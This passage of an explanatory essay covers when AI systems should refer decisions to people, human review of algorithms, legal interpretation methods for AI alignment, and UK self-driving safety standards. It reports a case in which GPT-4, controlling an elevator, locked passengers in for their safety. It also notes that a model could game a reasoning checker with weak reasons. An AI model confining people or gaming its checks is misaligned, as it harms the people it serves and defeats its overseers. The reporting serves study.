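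A shop's AI that sent every question to its user, the manager, would often be asking the wrong person. The manager can decide how much to spend on floor patrols, but a safety engineer can tell it how slippery a cooking oil is. Only a customer can agree to appear in a training video about her own fall. A regulator can set a limit for every shop, and a court decides whether this shop breached its duty of care. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the operator, such as a judge or a recruiter. The defendant or job applicant may have far more at stake.

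Some institutions reserve decisions for people on grounds of authority, regardless of how often the AI is wrong. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, has published a table of risks that appears in the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The table allows AI to recommend a sentence if a person reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision, but it lists automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or health as too consequential to delegate. The R Street Institute also reports that the California Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to bar judges from delegating decision-making authority to AI.

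### A threshold for referral

When the only reason for referral is better judgment, the choice is a matter of cost. Let *e* be the system's chance of error, *h* the reviewer's chance of error, *L* the loss from an error and *C* the cost of a review. The system should refer the case when

*e* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *C*.

Suppose an AI system decides small insurance claims, and each wrong decision costs $1,000. A human reviewer gets 3% of claims wrong, and a review costs $30. Referring a claim therefore costs $60 on average, $30 for the review and $30 in expected errors. If the system has a 5% chance of being wrong, its expected loss is $50, so it should decide the claim itself. At 10% its expected loss is $100, so it should refer the claim. The two options cost the same at 6%, so the system should refer claims when its chance of error is higher than that.

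Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer". *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the rule slightly differently: a system should ask an expert when the expected reduction in loss, given what it knows about the case, exceeds the expert's fee. The particular case matters because claims that confuse a machine may confuse people too. If reviewers get 8% of those claims wrong instead of 3%, referral costs $110, and the system should decide the claim itself even when it has a 10% chance of error.

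The cost of a review also changes from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, so each referral can delay the next. If a backlog raises the cost of a review from $30 to $75, the threshold rises to $105, and the system should again keep a claim with a 10% chance of error. This is sensible if reviewers are there only to reduce mistakes. If they are there because the system lacks the authority to decide, a backlog doesn't change that.

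The calculation also depends on the system's estimate of its own reliability. A system that is wrong 10% of the time but puts its error rate at 4% will send reviewers none of the claims it should. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not only on their competence.

Asking a person for one piece of information may work better than handing over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which the machine has one fact, the expert has another, and the right answer depends on both. Either one deciding alone would be right only half the time, but a system that asks the expert for the missing fact and combines the two is always right. For instance, a robot might detect how far the oil has spread, while an employee knows that a school party is about to arrive. A system can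 also give the expert information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses both which expert to ask and what advice to give them, and it adds advice when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of providing it.

### When nobody agrees what an error is

The threshold makes sense for a claim with the wrong date on it, but it works badly for an open standard, under which competent people can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

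Suppose experienced safety managers split 60 to 40 on whether an eight-minute delay is careless, and the system gives the majority's answer. If an error means disagreeing with a randomly chosen manager, the system's error rate is 40%. A reviewer chosen at random from the same group would have an error rate of 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). If an error loses $1,000 and a review costs $30, the expected cost is $400 when the system decides and $510 when it refers the case. Referral is never worthwhile on this measure, however opinion splits, because a random reviewer can't agree with other managers more often than the majority's answer does. The formula would therefore keep people out of the cases that most need their judgment.

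Disagreement could instead be a reason for referral. Before releasing a system, its developer could ask a dozen qualified people to judge a range of sample cases, and have the system refer the kinds of case on which at least a quarter of them disagree with the majority. The system would then refer the eight-minute delay, but not a careless practice that the whole trade accepts. It would also sometimes refer cases where the judges disagree only about the facts, and a better sensor may help more with those than a manager's judgment.

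The decision to refer a case should also depend on how high the stakes are and whether the action can be undone. Managers may disagree about which of two dry aisles the robot should sweep first, but the stakes are too low to justify calling one of them. If a shop's AI is about to delete old camera footage that includes a customer's fall, deleting it could destroy the evidence for her claim, whereas keeping it for another day does almost no harm and the shop can still delete it later. A reasonable replacement for the threshold would be to refer a case when qualified people disagree and either the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo. Someone still has to decide which stakes count as high, and that person also needs the authority to do so.

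### Chang's Parity Framework

In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang proposes, more specifically, that machines should refer hard choices to people, meaning choices between options that are on a par. Chang would let a machine flip a coin when it is merely uncertain or its options are incomparable, but thinks that being on a par never in itself justifies a coin flip.

A draft paper by Chang (2025), *Aligning AI with Human Values*, sets out a design called the Parity Framework, which begins with the data a system uses. Developers normally substitute something measurable for a value, and the substitute can fail. For example, Amazon once built a recruitment tool that looked for applicants who resembled its past successful hires. Because most of those hires were men, the tool marked down applications that mentioned a women's chess club. Chang wants systems to work from evaluative judgments instead,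 such as a reliable judge's view that an applicant is productive.

She also wants many small algorithms, each covering choices in which the same things matter, instead of one large general algorithm. A good factory manager and a good philosophy professor need different qualities, so hiring them calls for different algorithms. A shop might need one algorithm for spills and another for suspected shoplifting, where a customer's reputation is at stake.

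Each algorithm can give one of four answers about a pair of options: choose A, choose B, flip a coin, or treat the choice as hard. In Chang's example, a widget factory has two leading applicants. Arun is very productive but a poor team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The system labels the choice as hard and sends both files to the hiring committee.

After discussing the files, the committee might commit to productivity on the firm's behalf. The system then raises the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, without changing any other ranking it has already delivered, and uses the new setting for later applicants. Or the committee might "drift", choosing Arun without deciding that productivity matters more. The system records that choice but still treats the pair as a hard case.

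Chang insists that the commitment must be real. Even a machine that could perfectly predict what the committee would commit to could not make the commitment for it. Suppose the committee only pretends to favor productivity, and a later applicant, Charlie, is slightly more productive than another, Delicia. The system will rank Charlie higher without flagging the choice, although the committee would have found it hard. The system may also flag a choice as hard when the committee would find it easy.

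The framework gives people a say over the weights and records when they used it. But the results depend on the order in which cases arrive. Two branches of a shop could start with identical systems, face different hard choices about cameras, and end up giving privacy different weights. Chang accepts this, because people's values also develop through the choices they happen to face. That seems fine when a firm is deciding what sort of colleagues it wants. It is harder to accept when the firm is deciding how much care it owes customers, because customers of both branches have the same legal claim to reasonable care and took no part in either manager's commitment. Courts limit such divergence through precedent and appeals, and a legal version of the framework would need something similar.

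The design is also at an early stage. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models, with recruitment as one of its main subjects. The philosopher Kit Fine is working on the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of a value for each. Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell that the change would be expensive but necessary (*Ruth Chang*).

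Wang replies that human review is often impractical. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and create new dangers. Wang expects the same problem in financial trading, healthcare and war. When nobody can review a hard choice, the system could pick at random. Wang thinks a coin flip is fine for some choices, such as the one between Lisbon and Barcelona. Engineers could also try to build a system that resolves hard choices by revising its own goals, but Wang considers this risky.

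Chang concedes that her model may be too slow for some uses and concludes that AI is less suitable for fields with many hard choices. That conclusion isn't justified if the alternative is a tired person who makes the same choices worse. Wang's objection is strongest against referring small, frequent choices, such as which way to drive around a puddle, to a person one at a time. It is weaker against asking people beforehand how the system should treat a class of cases, though some cases will always fall outside the classes they thought of.

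### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Referring a decision to a person improves it only if that person overrides the AI in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who had an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

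Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. In cases near the cutoff, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges who release someone on a tool's advice take less of the blame if that person commits a crime.

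This matters for open standards because a recommendation contains a tradeoff that a prediction does not. The same 20% risk of rearrest could support release or detention, depending on how one weighs liberty against safety. Whoever set Kentucky's cutoff made that tradeoff for every case, and the judges partly adopted it. The effect may not last, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier study by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their previous practice.

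Results from child protection are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on decisions about which families to investigate. Workers who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities between groups than workers without one, and smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income than the algorithm would have produced alone.

Human review can be a formality even when no AI is involved. In Los Angeles, if a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys spend about four minutes on average checking each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 of these requests. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

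Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. They asked 66 law students to review cases, some with the assistant and some without. With it, students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

That result probably depends heavily on the task. A student can check a payment date by reading the quoted page, but can't look up whether eight minutes was too long to leave oil on a floor. The students also had up to ten minutes per case. The court handles as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, which takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The research assistants who checked the cases carefully for the study needed 14.1 minutes per case, which would come to about 7,000 hours a year.

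When a standard is open, researchers can test reviewers without knowing the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) does this for college admissions, where reviewers weigh several criteria that have no common scale. It tests whether a different score would lead to a different decision about the same applicant. If arbitrary changes in the score change the decision, the reviewer isn't filtering them out. The paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

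Public confidence is a poor guide to whether review works. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a machine's decisions less fair than a human's. The difference disappeared overall if a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even with minimal scrutiny, though among Black liberals it only shrank. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. The American Arbitration Association's new AI service could test this concern. Its technology chief says the idea is to "let the AI lead" while a person reviews and validates the output, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*.

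Several measures make approval less automatic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the system's output, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have a workload that leaves time to think. Managers should also audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed. Canada goes further with the system that sorts visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) explains that officers do not learn the system's sorting rules or see its analysis. This keeps the system from influencing their judgment, but it also means they can't notice when it has sorted an application badly.

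### When nobody can answer in time

If the only employee is busy with the customer who fainted, the robot has to deal with the oil on its own. One option is a cautious default, which limits the harm until a person can decide. For example, the robot could guard the oil and keep calling for help.

Caution also has drawbacks. While the robot guards one puddle, it leaves others uncleaned and may block a customer in a wheelchair. If it stops for every shiny patch, employees will start to ignore its calls. Suppose each stop costs the shop $2, and driving past real oil creates a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury, an expected loss of $500. The robot should then stop whenever the chance that a patch is oil exceeds 0.4%. If the injury counts as $10,000, that threshold rises to 2%. The instruction to "be cautious" doesn't set the threshold, so whoever designs the default has to weigh safety against convenience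 in advance.

Some defaults protect against only one kind of mistake. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that is allowed to queue people for human review but not to reject anyone on its own. This is a good rule if a wrongful refusal is the worst outcome and reviewers work quickly. But a hungry family waiting six weeks for review also goes without food, and nobody has to take responsibility for refusing them.

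In other cases it isn't clear which option is the cautious one. Holding a defendant until a judge is available protects the public from a possible crime, while releasing him protects his liberty and perhaps his job. The law sometimes favors one option. Albright describes the legal aim of bail as setting the lowest bail that will ensure public safety and the defendant's return to court, so whoever wants stricter terms has to justify them. Where the law favors neither option, the default should be chosen by someone with the authority to make the postponed decision. It should also have a time limit, because a temporary measure becomes the final decision if nobody reviews it.

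## Can legal methods of interpretation guide an AI's judgment?

Suppose a shop instructs its cleaning robot never to leave a spill unattended. While the robot is guarding an oil spill, a child drops a glass jar of sauce in the next aisle. The robot can't attend to both, so it will break the instruction whatever it does. A judge applying a statute like this would study its wording, consider its purpose, look at how courts had decided similar cases, and give reasons that a higher court could review. Some researchers want AI systems to use these methods, which don't require copying people's verdicts or measuring safety and convenience on a single scale.

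### Law as content, method and structure

Alignment means choosing suitable values for AI systems and getting the systems to act on them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe three ways law could help.

Law can supply the content of an AI system's duties if the system obeys the laws that would bind a person in its place, even where those laws don't apply to machines. A model that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, for example. Researchers often call this law-following AI, and some want legislatures to place legal duties on the systems themselves. Developers would have to decide whose law the system follows, which is easy for a robot in one shop but hard for an assistant whose developer, servers and user are in three different countries. This approach works well for a speed limit but helps less with negligence, because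 the law requires reasonable care and the system still has to work out what that is.

Law can also supply a method for reading unclear instructions. In one of Kolt and colleagues' examples, a system has a general instruction to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to use public information to identify who owns some anonymous social media accounts. The system could compare the request with earlier decisions and consider what the privacy instruction was meant to protect.

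Legal relationships can serve as models for the relationship between an AI system and its user. Under agency law, an employee must stay within the authority the employer has granted and must sometimes ask for clarification. An AI assistant that makes purchases could do the same, and could also disclose conflicts of interest, as company directors do.

The main argument for using law is its legitimacy. Elected legislatures pass laws in public and can repeal them, while company employees write most of the principles that AI systems follow today. This argument is strong for using the content of laws but weaker for using legal methods of interpretation. If a robotics company writes a robot's instructions, voters have no say in them, even if the robot interprets them as a judge would.

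Kolt and colleagues regard law as a minimum, because it doesn't cover many moral questions and some laws are unjust. They say an AI system should refuse to follow laws that support genocide, but warn that systems free to choose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law.

### What the methods leave open

Kolt and colleagues list the ambiguity of law as an open question, but they argue that any instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous and that legal systems at least have partial remedies, such as precedent and the canons of construction (traditional maxims for reading legal texts). These remedies can conflict. In the case of the chicken coop with iron wheels, a judge who followed the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" might have acquitted Burr, while one who followed the statute's purpose would have convicted him. Kolt and colleagues deliberately take no side between theories of interpretation,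 but a developer has to choose one, and that choice will sometimes decide the case.

The methods provide less guidance on a standard such as reasonable care, and they reach their limits sooner. The text requires an evaluation, and the purpose, to prevent harm without sacrificing too much else, restates the tradeoff. Precedent helps most, but only when an earlier case is similar enough. Kolt and colleagues say that balancing and proportionality tests let the law weigh competing values in a socially acceptable way. The institutions that apply the tests may achieve this, but the tests don't specify how much weight each value should get.

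Kolt and colleagues also write that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments that reasoning from precedent requires, or reason well enough from general principles such as fairness. For ordinary legal analysis, this now looks too pessimistic, given the perfect scores in Posner and Saran's choice-of-law experiment and the much more capable models released since. Whether models weigh contested values well is harder to say. Arbel found that models were better at identifying relevant considerations than at weighing them, and where competent judges disagree, researchers have no agreed answer to score models against. They can still measure how often different interpreters of a rule reach the same answer, which is a more modest goal.

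### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which GPT-4 controls an elevator. The researchers told it to follow Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their safety. It then interpreted "harm" in the same law differently and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

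Such shifts matter because some developers train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and the developer uses those judgments for further training. If the judging model interprets "harm" broadly in one case and narrowly in the next, the trained model learns from inconsistent judgments.

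To measure the problem, He and colleagues imagine a set of reasonable interpreters who each read a rule and a record of what an AI did, then decide whether the AI complied. An interpreter counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support for its method, and reasons without contradicting itself. He and colleagues chose twelve methods. One is to read rules narrowly, as textualist judges do, and another is to read them broadly in light of their purpose. The other ten come from canons of construction, such as the omitted-case canon, under which judges should not add what a text leaves out.

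The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly the answers are spread. If the only answers are yes and no, and a share *p* of the interpreters says yes, the entropy is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve interpreters, a split of eleven to one gives 0.41 and a split of eight to four gives 0.92.

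He and colleagues propose two remedies for high entropy. One is to revise the rule, as a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other is to limit the methods interpreters may use, as canons limit judges. They write that a smaller set of methods cannot produce more disagreement than the full set, but this isn't generally true. If ten of the twelve interpreters say yes and two say no, the entropy is 0.65. If only the two dissenters and two of the others remain, it rises to 1. Whether a limit helps therefore depends on which methods remain.

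### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested limits on interpretation by using five openly available language models as judges. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and applied them to real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the judges disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations. One required answers to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

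He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and had the models judge 5,000 conversations, first without guidance and then with each of the twelve methods. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no guidance. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

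The models also had their own tendencies when interpreting rules. All five tended to interpret rules broadly, but most interpreted a few narrowly, including one against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions. A company that replaces its judging model could therefore change what a rule requires, even if the wording stays the same.

For the other remedy, one model played all twelve interpreters, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules that divided them most. In one version, the smaller model proposed ten new wordings in each round, and the pipeline kept the one that led to the least disagreement. In the other, He and colleagues trained the smaller model with rewards for greater agreement and for staying close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations they had not used earlier. The table shows four of the rules.

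| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect everyone's privacy, property rights and similar interests | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
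| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy for the fifth rule, about torture and slavery, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. One wording of this rule requires answers to oppose torture, while the other only forbids them to condone it, which is a different duty. He and colleagues are inconsistent about which wording came first. For each revision they selected, most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

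Much of the original disagreement may have had little to do with values. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe. One interpreter could say that the recipe fails to "respect everyone's privacy" because it does nothing for anyone's privacy, and another could say that it complies because it harms nobody's. The revised wording, "do not infringe", resolves this disagreement. Constitutional AI never checks whether a rule is relevant to a conversation, as He and colleagues point out. If cases like the recipe explain a large part of the entropy, the revisions mostly removed unwanted confusion, which is a real gain.

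### When disagreement is worth keeping

The same procedure could damage a standard. Suppose a shop tells its robot to clear up spills "within a reasonable time", and the twelve interpreters disagree about a delay of eight minutes. Changing the phrase to either "within five minutes" or "within fifty minutes" would bring the entropy for that case to zero. The reward for staying close to the original would do little to distinguish the two, because it counts changed characters, and "five" and "fifty" differ by only three. A human reviewer would reject fifty minutes, but might accept either five or ten as faithful to the original, although they strike different balances between safety and cost.

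Limiting the methods of interpretation has a similar effect. If every interpreter must read the instruction narrowly, they may all conclude that eight minutes is acceptable because the instruction doesn't forbid it. They would agree because they used the same method, and they could all be wrong, as models sometimes are when they give the same answer. He and colleagues accept that their revisions may not match what the rulemaker intended, and that reasonable people sometimes value ambiguity.

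The entropy score doesn't show whether a text is badly written or deliberately open. To find out, a developer could show the disputed cases to the people who wrote the rule. If the shop's managers say at once that broken glass counts as a spill, they had an answer and failed to write it down, so they should revise the instruction. If they say that eight minutes might be fine, depending on what the employees were doing, they meant to leave room for judgment, and a fixed time limit would remove it. Entropy would then be useful for finding hard cases for the managers to discuss. He and colleagues compiled a list of such cases for their rewriting experiment by collecting conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which on a yes-or-no question means that at least four of the twelve interpreters disagreed with the rest.

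### Storing past decisions

The managers could record their decisions instead of rewriting the instruction. Each decision would make the standard a little more definite while leaving it open. Case-based approaches to alignment similarly store earlier decisions for a system to consult when it meets a new case. Kolt and colleagues cite several such projects, including one by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that uses precedents to guide both people and AI.

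It can be hard to tell which earlier case is similar. Leaving rice on the floor for eight minutes isn't much like leaving oil there for eight minutes. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains the philosopher John Horty's answer using Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. If a court bans a moped because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun, the court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must then ban a motorized scooter if the same two reasons apply. It must allow a child's tricycle, because there is no reason to ban it. No court has ranked an ambulance's use in emergencies against other reasons, so the later court may allow or ban the ambulance, and its decision extends the ranking.

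The same could work for spills. If the managers decide that a customer's warning outranks a queue at the till, the robot's software can apply that ranking in every branch. If the only employee is helping an injured child, the ranking doesn't cover the case and the software should call someone. But reasons also vary in strength, which a simple ranking doesn't capture. For example, a warning ten seconds before a fall is much weaker evidence of carelessness than one eight minutes before it.

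Heydari and Leowald expect precedent to narrow open texture over time. This is plausible for a word like "vehicle" but less so for reasonable care, because juries decide many of those cases without giving reasons, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next. Settled questions can also reopen. In 1992 a US appeals court held that a construction platform was not a "vessel". In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, the lower court relied on that precedent to hold that a dredge, a machine for digging underwater, was not a vessel either. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that it was. So a store of past decisions also needs a way to correct them.

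### Checking an argument without checking its conclusion

Heydari and Leowald's own proposal concerns the structure of legal arguments. A language model would translate the law into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes. A small, separate program would then check the translation. Catala represents a legal provision as a general rule with exceptions, and reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once. Suppose a shop requires employees to clear spills within five minutes, but allows ten in an emergency and only one at the entrance. For an emergency at the entrance, the program would report a conflict instead of picking a time limit. Catala has already helped uncover an error in the software that calculates family benefits in France.

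For questions with a definite answer, such as a filing deadline, the checker would guarantee that the result followed from the translated rules. For open-textured questions, it would guarantee only that the argument covered every required step in the right order. Heydari and Leowald illustrate this with the test from *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which helps courts decide whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a written reason. The checker rejects an argument that skips a factor but can't verify whether the activity is economic.

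A similar checker could require any decision about a spill to consider how long the oil was there, what the staff knew, what faster cleaning would have cost and whether anyone else needed help. It would reject a decision that ignored the injured child, but not one that gave her too little weight. The check would still help a customer who wants to contest the decision, by showing which parts of it depended on judgment.

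But even the test's structure can be contested. In Heydari and Leowald's version of the *Lopez* test, an activity that isn't economic fails regardless of the other factors. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court leaned that way but declined to adopt a categorical rule. The translation would therefore settle a question that the Court left open. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a translation may encode the wrong rule.

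Heydari and Leowald also want to train models on the checker's verdicts, and argue that a model can't game a checker that never certifies an invalid result. Their argument holds for deadlines if the translation is right. For an open standard, a model could pass by writing a weak reason beside every factor, and the training might reward it for doing so. They have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems.

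### What developers publish

Developers already publish documents that models have to interpret. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The guidance is now based on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining under human oversight.

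The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec's absolute prohibitions have not changed. Below them is a hierarchy in which only OpenAI can set "root-level" rules, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can displace guidelines. The Spec now puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to stop models from exposing private information or breaking applicable laws.

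The rest depends more on interpretation. Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and ask when it is unclear. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can say so, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Parts of the Spec resemble negligence law, in which foreseeability and custom also matter. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

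OpenAI has also endorsed a form of purposive interpretation. *Our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains that the Model Spec's preamble should help resolve doubts about how to apply it, so the document's stated goals matter. The October 2025 version listed three, including protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). Purposive interpretation, which serves a legislature's aims when a judge applies it to a statute, may therefore serve the company's aims when a model applies it to this document.

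Kolt and colleagues note that the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted. The 2026 version no longer incorporates such texts and tries to deal with conflicts between principles. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Canons of construction suit rules of action better, because an interpreter can compare conduct with specific words. A description of good character works more like a standard, so the interpreter has to evaluate conduct from the start.

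Examples could help with either kind of document, as precedents do in law, if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, because several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't show which consideration should take priority when they conflict.

AI models also do not always follow their published guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

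OpenAI wrote the document, trained the models and ran those tests. Legal systems divide such work between institutions, so someone who thinks a judge has misread a statute can appeal to other judges. Kolt and colleagues recommend independent testing of AI systems and public reports of when they break the law, which would let outsiders challenge a developer's interpretation. A customer who slips while a robot is guarding the wrong spill can already sue the shop, but the court would decide whether the shop took reasonable care, not whether the robot interpreted its instructions correctly.

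## How is due care specified for self-driving cars?

Courts usually decide after a crash whether a driver took due care. With self-driving cars, a government has to decide beforehand whether to allow a car on the road, and engineers have to choose how far it stays behind the vehicle in front. Both need a more exact account of careful driving than a jury has to give.

### Careful and competent drivers

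Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary will use to decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The statement must aim to ensure that authorized cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

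The government's advisers on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, had considered three possible standards. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of the statement, lists them:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
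- safer overall than the average human driver

The choice of standard could decide whether a fleet is allowed on the road. Suppose that over a certain distance average drivers would cause 100 serious crashes, and careful and competent drivers would cause 40. A fleet that caused 60 would be safer than average drivers but less safe than careful and competent ones. If the standard were a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, a fleet would fail it by causing one such crash.

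Everyone who answered the Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary choose. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% were against. Several wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

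The June 2026 draft keeps the standard of a careful driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond the international rules and delay cars that could prevent crashes. The argument about delay depends on which drivers the cars replace, because a car that only matches a careful driver makes the road safer when it replaces a drunk or distracted driver, but not when it replaces a careful one.

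Some respondents thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low for machines that never get tired. The same objection applies to machines imitating people in general. Members of the public who discussed the standard in six workshops were moderately positive about it, and they liked it more once they understood that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one.

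### Behavior instead of crash rates

A respondent and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department rejected this mainly because small trials can't provide enough data. Suppose careful drivers cause one serious crash every 10 million miles. A trial fleet that was three times as dangerous would still have about a 55% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as careful drivers.

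Some roads are also much more dangerous than others, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorize them.

The draft instead describes how a careful and competent driver behaves. Most people in the workshops and an earlier call for evidence had also described such a driver by behavior, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting well with other people and adapting to the conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for cars that keep themselves in lane. Under that approach, a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

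The draft turns these themes, and a few concerns specific to machines, into ten principles. Obeying speed limits is close to a rule, but most of the principles are standards. A car must keep "safe margins" in bad weather, for example, and respond to hazards in a "contextually appropriate" way. Examiners can test ten specific principles more easily than one general standard, but they still have to decide how many meters make a safe margin. The principles can also conflict. A car at a red light with an ambulance behind it may have to choose between obeying the signal and making way, and the draft does not rank the two.

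Another principle is that a car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Total crashes can fall even as the risk to one group rises. If crashes that injure people in cars fell from 90 to 30 while those that injure pedestrians rose from 10 to 15, the total would fall by more than half, but walking would be more dangerous.

The draft also limits whose driving a developer may use as a model. Data from human drivers should come from comparable places and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This rules out copying drivers who text, but it doesn't settle how much room to give a cyclist, because careful drivers differ on that.

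The Department infers that if every car behaves like a careful driver, the roads will become safer. This is plausible but not certain, because machines may make mistakes that people don't. As a check, the Act requires the government to report every year on how the cars are performing.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. The government appears not to have published a final statement by early December.

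The British company Wayve runs London's first robotaxis with Uber. The cars still have a human driver because they are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have one (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Britain created a permit for driverless services in May, but nobody was using it when Popa wrote in September.

### The UN regulation

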